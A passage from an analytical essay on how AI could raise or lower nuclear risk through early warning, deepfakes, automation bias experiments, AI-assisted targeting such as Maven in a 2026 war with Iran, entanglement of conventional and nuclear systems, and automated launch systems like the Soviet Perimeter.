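For a country with most of its warheads on hidden submarines, L might be 5, giving a threshold of about 0.95. For a country that expected to lose its whole arsenal, L might be 100, giving a threshold of 0.50. Both would wait after a satellite alarm in a calm period. In a severe crisis, the same alarm would raise p to 0.99, above both thresholds, so secure forces do not by themselves rule out a launch by mistake. But they do reduce what a country would lose by waiting for the radar if the attack were real. If the radar then saw nothing, p would fall to about 0.50, well below the secure country's threshold but roughly equal to the insecure country's.

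The prior is a judgement, and AI may influence it. Suppose that in a calm period an AI-written intelligence summary wrongly persuades a leader that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The next satellite alarm will then seem 91 per cent likely to be true instead of 9 per cent. The summary has had as much effect as a radar confirmation, even though it was not part of the warning system.

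For this reason, AI would still influence decisions about warnings even if it were kept out of the warning system. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, cautions that AI in purely conventional military systems may still affect the conditions in which nuclear decisions are made. Shanahan is particularly concerned that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. They could also count the same evidence twice if the satellite pictures behind a worrying summary are also used to assess the alarm.

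### Forged evidence from outside

After an alarm, officials look for anything that might confirm it. According to Dumbacher's article, which the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg carried in translation, American officials would examine satellite data on known military sites, as well as foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and local news reports. They would then decide what to pass to their superiors and how to present it. Forged material could reach these officials through the statements, social media and news reports.

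Forged evidence could also reach a leader directly. Dumbacher points out that President Trump sees deepfakes (convincing fake or altered video, images or audio) on his phone and sometimes reposts them. American law does not require a president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike, so officials might not get a chance to correct a false impression.

Making such forgeries no longer takes a state's resources. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) observed that almost anyone involved in a conflict could produce realistic audio and video of the other side's leaders. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another appeared to show Vladimir Putin interrupting state television to announce a full mobilisation. The forgers were evidently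 trying to influence soldiers and the public, and neither video is known to have misled a government. But a false report that a nuclear-armed state is mobilising could raise a rival's estimate of p.

A case closer to nuclear decision-making came in October 2022, when Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) summarises an article in which Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance Russia's possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon. She says he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. This is an interpretation of Putin's motives. The claims mattered mainly because a nuclear-armed government was making them, and probably much less because of the quality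 of the forgeries.

In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Herbert Lin uses three hypothetical scenarios to explore how a crisis could escalate. As Drollette describes them, AI distorts what leaders perceive, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear states send each other. The scenarios don't show how likely such escalation is.

Widespread forgery also makes genuine recordings less informative, much as decoys make reports of missile movements less informative. Suppose that a genuine recording of a leader ordering an attack used to leak before one attack in ten, and that a convincing fake used to appear in one in a thousand crises in which no attack was coming. Such a recording would have raised p from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If convincing fakes now appear in one crisis in twenty, whether or not an attack is coming, a recording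 should raise p only to about 3 per cent.

A leader who still trusts alarming evidence as much as before AI made forgery easier will greatly overestimate the danger. Reassuring evidence also becomes less useful, even a genuine recording of the rival ordering its forces to stand down.

### What checking would catch

Forgeries are easiest to expose when the event they describe would leave physical traces. A full mobilisation fills railway stations and barracks, and satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. A government that saw the fake Putin announcement could have checked for unusual troop movements and found none.

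Inspectors can check some claims on the ground. After Russia made its dirty bomb allegations, the International Atomic Energy Agency sent inspectors to three sites in Ukraine. They reported no sign of work on a dirty bomb, but only more than a week after the allegations began. That might be soon enough in a crisis over troops or sanctions, but it would be too late after a missile warning.

Forged orders inside a military network should be easier to stop than a faked telephone call in a familiar voice, because launch orders carry codes that a forger would also have to obtain. Shanahan mentions fabricated statements by leaders and disinformation aimed at internal military communications.

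A statement of intent is harder to verify. If a recording seems to show a rival's president approving an attack, calling to ask won't settle whether it is real, because the president would deny it either way. The call may still help, because the two leaders can agree on steps that each side can observe, such as ending a military exercise.

The hardest case combines a forgery with a real event. Dumbacher imagines an American leader who, after watching a deepfake, mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an ally. Officials could confirm with sensors that the missile flew or the ships fired, but not that the deepfake's explanation was true. In a hurry, they could easily mistake evidence of the event for evidence of the explanation.

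Checking evidence also takes staff. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. A forger could exploit this by producing hundreds of poor fakes to delay the analysts who would otherwise expose a good one.

Detection software can help, but forgers can test their fakes against it before releasing them. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, trusts institutional safeguards more than digital ones. In a nuclear crisis, institutional safeguards could include a rule about who must vouch for a recording before it reaches the president. Dumbacher recommends that participants in emergency conferences consider only verified, unaltered data. Such a rule would work well for the official briefing, but the president could still see unverified material on a phone.

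### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

After all these checks, a person still has to decide whether to trust the machine's output. They can rely on it more than its reliability warrants (automation bias) or reject it even though it is more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion).

Both relying too heavily on automated systems and rejecting their correct results have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. An automated aid had misidentified aircraft, and the crews routinely relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

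Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice in a study of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely obscured. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

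People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and greater knowledge makes them more careful.

The differences are fairly small, and they concern how often people changed their answers. Changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants had identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5, so most had good reason to take advice. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there were probably few experts at the top of the scale. One result does concern accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, good use of the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly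 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

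| In easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft does not seem to explain the whole difference. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging, because trust in a system should depend on how well it has been tested.

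Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. But their measure appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If 702 people each played five easier rounds, with a four in nine chance of AI advice in each, about 1,560 rounds would have included advice, which is close to the 1,592 covered by the analysis of the public. If so, someone who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower than 45 per cent.

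The comparison has other limits. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets had more military training and more instruction in AI, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they overlook something that the machine fails to flag.

Neither experiment tested nuclear warning. Participants committed themselves to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which probably made them more willing to stick to that answer. A warning officer usually sees the machine's assessment first and has no earlier judgement to defend. About half the advice in the experiments was also wrong, whereas a good warning system would be right in nearly every check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation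 is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' low error rate is a hopeful sign about training, but it may therefore be a poor guide to how an officer would respond after years of accurate warnings.

Suppose an officer, judging independently of the machine, accepts 90 per cent of true alarms and 10 per cent of false ones. In the calm case, the officer's agreement raises the probability that an alarm is true from 9 per cent to about 47 per cent. If the officer simply accepts every alarm, the probability stays at 9 per cent, but everyone further up the chain believes that a person has checked it. Recording the officer's reading of the raw data before showing the machine's result would help to keep the two judgements separate.

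### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz thinks the balance between these errors will change over time, as people go through three stages of adopting a new technology. In the first, which he calls the automation bias period, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver. In the second, the trust gap, they trust it too little, because accidents and disappointments have made them wary while the technology has kept improving. In the third, calibration, experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do.

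He illustrates the trust gap with the American Civil War, in which Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Their army probably fought less effectively as a result. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

For early warning, Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous, because a military might rely on an algorithm that is not ready. In the second stage, a military might reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. But he adds that a small trust gap could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

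Secure retaliatory forces make that argument stronger. A country whose submarines will survive can still retaliate after the warheads land if it doubts a true warning, but it cannot undo a launch ordered on a false one. A country that expects to lose its weapons risks much more by doubting a true warning, and its officers may face pressure to accept the machine's warning.

The stages describe a common pattern, though Horowitz calls the model notional. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of exaggerated hopes. Nuclear warning may never reach the third stage. People learn how far to trust a machine by finding out when it was right, but warning officers see many false alarms and no real attacks. Developers may also replace the software before users learn its weaknesses.

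A well-calibrated officer would not trust every alarm equally, because the same alarm might be 9 per cent likely to be true in a calm week and 99 per cent likely in a severe crisis. An officer who has correctly dismissed ten alarms in peacetime has learned a habit that could be wrong in a crisis. Exercises would therefore have to vary the political background as well as the signals on the screen.

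### The case for AI in early warning

Some specialists expect AI to make false warnings less common. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities that AI and other commercial technologies offer, and new routes to escalation among the risks. Agahi describes several uses. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for patterns in the data that indicate a faulty sensor. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

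A filter that removed nine out of ten false alarms and no real ones would raise the probability that an alarm in the calm case is true from about 9 per cent to about 50. Officers would also face far fewer alarms, but they would get less practice in rejecting false ones and might come to believe every alarm that remained. Horowitz adds that software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Leaving the job entirely to people is also risky, because they make mistakes when they are tired or badly trained.

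An AI program that can only flag an alarm as doubtful adds a check, as long as it uses different evidence from the alarm. A program that combines all the sensors into a single verdict removes the independence that made the radar useful. The first kind might wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, but a country that can retaliate afterwards can tolerate that risk. Dumbacher would keep AI out of nuclear early warning altogether, because she thinks the danger of invented or forged attacks outweighs the benefits. Her argument is strongest against systems that interpret the whole situation and much weaker against a narrow tool for detecting a broken sensor.

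Horowitz also replies to the pessimists that militaries want their weapons to work and like to keep control of them. They test new systems strictly, and doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI have already slowed the American military's adoption of it. On this view, many frightening scenarios assume that a military would give its most important warning task to software it could not test.

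This is persuasive for the formal warning system. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or launch procedures. Five months later, participants in the Washington roundtable said AI was already present in parts of the American command network. The two accounts may differ mainly in what counts as AI, since the term can refer to anything from maintenance software to a program that interprets an attack. The participants also thought that new uses were being developed faster than they were being tested.

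Military caution gives less protection outside the formal system. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to help identify targets. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. The strike was conventional and had no bearing on missile warning, but it shows that a military that generally wants reliable systems will not necessarily check intelligence carefully in wartime.

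Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in assessments that support nuclear options. An adviser could then tell the president that two alarming reports came from the same model. Disclosure would have to be routine, because Shanahan doubts that anyone would have time in a crisis to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence.

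## Faster conventional war and less time to decide

AI could leave leaders less time in a nuclear crisis even if no government connected it to a warning system. Armed forces want AI mainly for conventional fighting, where it helps them find targets and move units faster than an opponent can react. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, called this operating at "machine speed".

Horowitz explains how this could increase the nuclear danger. The side with better software destroys headquarters, air defences and supply depots faster than the other side can replace them. Leaders on the losing side start to fear that they will lose the war, or their lives, before they can properly consider using nuclear weapons. They may prepare for this by adopting launch on warning, which allows a launch on weaker evidence, or pre-delegation, which lets more people fire the weapons. They could also threaten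 to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war, and such a threat is hard to withdraw. An accident or misjudgement could therefore do more harm than before.

Leaders would react to the speed they expected, which might differ from the speed of a real war. Horowitz notes that faster missiles could create a similar fear, but he thinks AI is different because people may also hand their judgement over to the machine. Time pressure pushes people away from slower reasoning and towards the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1.

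SIPRI reached a similar view in its 2025 study of military AI outside nuclear systems. The study looked at decision-support software, which organises information, predicts events or recommends actions. Such software can be good at predicting physical events, such as where a missile will land, but it is much worse at predicting an opponent's intentions. SIPRI concludes that the software raises nuclear risk more by undermining the conditions in which people can use their judgement than by removing them from decisions. The study doesn't estimate how likely this is to cause a nuclear war, and it describes the subject as relatively underexplored.

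### What each posture does to the risk of a mistaken launch

Countries plan to launch on warning because they fear losing their missiles. If they instead waited for the warheads to land, a false alarm could not cause a launch, because no explosions would follow it. Under launch on warning, the national leader still makes the decision, but has to judge each alarm correctly from sensor reports alone while the supposed missiles are in flight. If a long crisis produced five serious false alarms and the leader had a 2 per cent chance of believing each, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 10 per cent.

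States differ in their exposure to this risk. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep some forces ready to launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy. China and India, which promise not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store their warheads away from the launchers in peacetime, so a hasty order would take longer to carry out. The United States does not say whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions, or only once an attack was over. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes this ambiguity as deliberate, because it leaves an attacker unsure what would follow a surprise strike.

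Leaders may pre-delegate launch authority because of a different fear, that an attack will kill them or cut their communications with the forces. Pre-delegation makes retaliation less dependent on one person's survival, but it lets more people start a nuclear war, and most of them would know less than the leader. If 20 commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the conditions for use had been met, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, but one false report could mislead many of them at once. Commanders would also need to hold launch codes in advance, which would weaken the usual protection against unauthorised use.

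The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that combined automation with conditional pre-delegation. In most accounts, if it detected signs of a nuclear attack, it would have tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. Analysts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz treats it as an example of the danger of relying on machines, but it could also have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait before launching, because they would have known that their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

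Some recent evidence suggests that conventional attacks can lead a state to widen its nuclear threats. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine puts more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including those by drones, as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI links the change to Russian concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. Russia may also have wanted to discourage Ukraine's Western supporters, so the change does not show that its leaders feared a sudden defeat.

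### Maven and the war with Iran

The best public evidence of how AI speeds up conventional war comes from the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI platform for targeting, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on a single map, and computer vision marks possible targets. When a user chooses one, the software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing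 it.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team in the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the comparison CSIS quotes is of staff numbers. An anonymous intelligence official credited language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed.

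The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't give the earlier figure. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) reports that a source told the Washington Post the system had turned weeks of battle planning into operations in almost real time. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

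It is unclear how much of this pace was due to AI. Anews reports that two sources said Maven, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built in, generated and ranked hundreds of possible targets during the preparations for war. But the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a military can hit, however many the software finds. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported in Al-Monitor (2026). The software had presumably not slowed down, so something else must have been limiting the pace by then.

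Fast strikes also did not bring a quick victory in the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the war as unresolved after nearly nine months, even though the American commander had reportedly warned by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. This is evidence against the fear that AI will let one side win a war before the other has time to think.

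But strikes in the first 24 hours killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A nuclear-armed government watching the war would have learned that a country can keep fighting for months after its leader is killed on the first day. That strengthens the case for pre-delegation much more than the case for launch on warning, which still needs a living leader to give the order.

Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the war is not evidence that a fast, AI-assisted conventional campaign creates pressure for nuclear use, though it shows how fast such a campaign can be. It also shows the American military's effort to put AI to conventional use. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority than AI in planning and intelligence. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel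 use Maven Smart System*).

### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

A conventional campaign could create nuclear pressure through entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, communications or weapons. Attacking these for conventional reasons also weakens the nuclear forces, or appears to. The problem was more limited during the Cold War because warning sensors watched almost exclusively for nuclear weapons, according to an article in War on the Rocks. American early-warning satellites now also detect conventional missiles and alert the defences that try to shoot them down. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

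Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this kind of attack an "incidental attack". He expects such attacks to become more likely as conventional weapons improve, and more dangerous because the United States removed backup systems after the Cold War to save money. New weapons can also give old equipment a conventional role. If the United States deploys non-nuclear glide weapons, which ground radars can barely detect, Russia will want to track them with its early-warning satellites, and the United States will have a military reason to attack those satellites.

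Acton (2018) identifies three ways an incidental attack could lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability:** the victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** the victim takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window:** the victim had planned to destroy enemy missiles before they could be launched, and fears that it will soon lose the sensors it needs to do so.

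Only crisis instability requires a state to believe its weapons are in danger. A state can misinterpret a warning even when its submarines are entirely safe.

AI could make incidental attacks more common by increasing the number of targets and reducing the time to examine each one. More than 2,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were command-and-control sites. In a war with Russia or China, some command-and-control sites would also serve nuclear forces. Software that ranked targets by their value in the conventional battle would tend to put these shared sites near the top, because so much depends on them. An officer approving hundreds of strikes a day would have little time to check whether a radar also served nuclear forces.

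The same software could include a list of sensitive sites and warn users before they attacked one, but somebody would have to ask for that feature. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request tools for preventing civilian harm and so do not get them. They might give even lower priority to protecting an enemy's nuclear communications.

Cyber operations are even harder to interpret. An intruder who only wants to read messages may need the same access as one who plans to block them. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI in a sophisticated attack on a space system supporting both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

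### A war in the Baltic

In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes how Russia might attack American early-warning satellites so its non-nuclear missiles could get past defences in Europe. This would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

Suppose a war over the Baltic states is a few days old, and American officials put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 1 in 100. Russian targeting software calculates that more missiles would get through if the defences lost their early warning, and it recommends disabling the satellites that provide it. A commander approves this within an hour. Several satellites go silent, and American technicians find an intruder in a ground station's network.

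How alarming this is depends on what the officials think the satellites are for. Suppose they put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 per cent and believe that Russia would blind the satellites before 80 per cent of nuclear attacks. If they understand the conventional motive, they might also expect Russia to blind the satellites in 20 per cent of wars that stay conventional. By Bayes' rule, their estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack should then rise to about 4 per cent. If they think the satellites have only a nuclear purpose, they might expect this in only 1 per cent of conventional wars, and their estimate would rise to about 45 per cent.

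A ground radar then reports incoming missiles, and there are no satellites to check it against. If the radar is wrong in 1 of every 100 checks, as in the earlier example, the officials who understood the conventional motive should now think an attack about 80 per cent likely, and the others about 99 per cent. In that example, a country with most of its warheads on hidden submarines had a threshold of about 95 per cent for launching on warning. With the same forces and the same radar report, the first group would wait and the second would launch. A country that expected to lose its whole arsenal, with a threshold of 50 per cent, would launch in either case.

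The percentages are invented, but they show why Acton's simplest recommendation could matter. He wants defence ministries to teach their officials, before any war, that an attack on shared equipment may have a conventional purpose. If officials had only minutes to respond instead of a day, they would not have time to ask specialists or telephone Moscow and would have to rely on what they already believed.

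Russian leaders could face the same problem. Russia Matters' *Entanglement* suggests that losing warning satellites might lead Moscow to start preparing to launch intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, Moscow would probably wait to launch until ground radars had confirmed the attack or an enemy had destroyed the radars. The second condition is worrying because a conventional missile or drone could also destroy a radar.

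Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack on nuclear equipment does not automatically cause escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Moscow had little reason to think a nuclear strike would follow. Moscow would find it much harder to interpret an American attack on the same radar calmly.

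### How much time AI takes away, and how much it gives back

AI cannot make a missile fly faster. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, with only minutes for regional missiles or those launched from submarines. Leaders have to share that time with the people who assess the alarm and those who carry out the order. Software that shortens the assessment gives leaders longer to decide. The times in this table are illustrative, in minutes:

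| Situation | Flight | Detection | Assessment | Order and launch | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 25 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| AI speeds up the assessment | 25 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| As above, but the satellites are lost | 25 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Missile from a nearby submarine, with AI | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In this example, AI gives leaders four more minutes to decide, but losing the satellites takes away ten. AI that helped an enemy disable satellites could therefore take more time from leaders than AI in the warning system gave them. When a missile is launched from nearby, even a perfect assessment leaves almost no time to decide.

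Hays thinks well-designed AI could allow more decision-makers to confer for longer. Sethi agrees that faster analysis can give leaders time, but warns that a faster war may also press them to act quickly. Their use of the extra minutes to think would depend on their procedures. Leaders can also slow a crisis on purpose. Sethi recalls that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time to reach a political settlement.

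Missile flight time limits how long leaders have to respond to an alarm, but they usually have days or months before losing a conventional war, and AI could shorten that time. Horowitz argues, however, that countries already plan for conventional defeat, including defeat at short notice, and that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He accepts that entangled conventional and nuclear command systems complicate this argument, because they could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war.

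Having a plan should make panic less likely. But if the plan calls for nuclear use when the army is collapsing, a faster collapse brings that moment forward and leaves less time for diplomacy, even if the country's missile submarines remain hidden. Suppose each day of fighting brings a 5 per cent chance of a ceasefire. The chance of reaching one before the army collapses is about 79 per cent if the army holds out for 30 days, but only about 23 per cent if it holds out for five.

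### If retaliation is secure

A country with secure forces can wait and still retaliate, so it has much less reason to launch on warning, however fast the conventional war is going. This supports Horowitz's view that confident states will take fewer risks. Yet the United States, which has some of the best-protected submarines in the world, has kept the option of launching on warning since long before the recent progress in AI. A government may therefore keep this posture even when secure forces make it unnecessary.

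China may be moving in the same direction. In 2019 Acton thought it was considering a posture of launching before an attack had landed, probably only during a crisis. SIPRI suspects that China's nuclear build-up reflects concern about advanced American conventional weapons, and expects those weapons to become more autonomous. China's leaders may already worry that their forces are too few or too exposed, and AI could add to that worry.

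The fear of losing a leader is harder to remove, because a hidden submarine still needs orders. Britain addresses this with "letters of last resort", in which each prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. A captain whose boat is safe could spend days establishing what had happened before acting. Commanders of mobile missiles near a fast-moving front would not have that time, and giving them launch authority in advance would be much more dangerous.

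Entanglement is dangerous even when retaliatory forces are secure, because it makes an attack seem more likely. In the Baltic example, secure forces kept the threshold at 0.95, but officials misunderstood the attack on the satellites, and their estimate of the probability of an attack still exceeded it. Ways of checking a rival's intentions, such as the military hotlines that SIPRI recommends, would help prevent this mistake, but more submarines would not.

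Secure retaliatory forces do least to prevent early nuclear threats. A state that is quickly losing a conventional war may threaten to use one or two nuclear weapons to stop it, without intending to disarm its opponent. The state's own secure arsenal makes the threat more serious, because the opponent cannot destroy that arsenal by striking first. But the opponent can retaliate, so carrying out the threat could be suicidal, and the opponent's leaders may think the threat is a bluff. If AI has shortened the war from months to days, they will have less time to find out whether the threat is real.

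## Signals of resolve and restraint when machines are involved

A government that threatens to use a nuclear weapon has to persuade its opponent that it is not bluffing. Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s that this is hard when both sides can retaliate, because carrying out the threat could destroy the country that made it, and the opponent knows this. A threat made on behalf of an ally is even harder to believe. President Charles de Gaulle of France questioned whether the United States would give up New York to save Paris.

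Leaders rely on signals, which are acts or statements meant to change what a rival believes about their intentions or capabilities. Some signals show resolve and others show restraint, and AI could affect both. A machine might carry out a threat that no sensible leader would, which could make the threat easier to believe. But because outsiders cannot see what a government has programmed its machines to do, they may be unable to tell whether such a threat, or a promise to keep people in charge, is real.

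### Making a suicidal threat believable

Schelling's first solution was to tie one's hands, which means making a threat or promise believable by ensuring that backing out would be damaging or impossible. He compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it in time, and the drivers crash if both do it.

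Schelling's second solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together on a cliff, neither will gain much by threatening to jump, since both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes it more likely that both will fall, and the other may give in to prevent that.

Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 10 to each, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. No sensible leader would choose to lose 100 to gain 10, but the same leader might accept a 5 per cent risk that the dispute escalates out of control into nuclear war, because the expected loss is only 5. The rival must then decide whether to run that risk too, and the state willing to accept more risk wins.

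Governments can signal resolve without AI. They can threaten in public, so that backing down would embarrass them at home, or raise the alert level of their missiles. They can also authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation), as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did for some circumstances. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that even then a person still has to decide to launch, and the rival may doubt that anyone would. A computer takes no account of whether a launch is suicidal unless someone programs it to. Suppose a leader hands the decision to a computer that will launch with 90 per cent probability when the rival crosses a line. If the rival would gain 10 by crossing the line and lose 100 in a launch, crossing it carries an expected loss of 90.

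### Perimeter

Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, is the closest known thing to such a machine. It would have passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker if the country's leaders stopped responding. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, said its designers considered a fully automatic version but built one that left the final step to the officers in the bunker. Some popular accounts instead describe a machine that could launch the whole arsenal by itself. It is unclear how well the sensors worked, and whether leaders had to switch the system on during a crisis or left part of it running. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be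 active in some form.

Perimeter is a poor example of tying hands, whichever account is right. The Soviet government kept it secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A system cannot deter a rival that does not know it exists. Perimeter was also meant to respond to a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and a threat to retaliate for that was already easy to believe.

The Dead Hand evidently still has some value to Russian politicians as a public threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to it during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines. Trump was responding more to Medvedev's taunts than to the system itself, and nobody suggested that Russia had activated it.

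A few American analysts want the United States to have something similar. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave too little time to order retaliation. Almost all other specialists, including those who are fairly optimistic about AI, think removing people from the decision would be very risky.

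### The Estonia experiments

Nobody has used an automated launch system to coerce a rival, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. They chose a case in which sceptics would expect a nuclear threat to fail. Two such sceptics, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, have found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state achieve anything beyond defending itself. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

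The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

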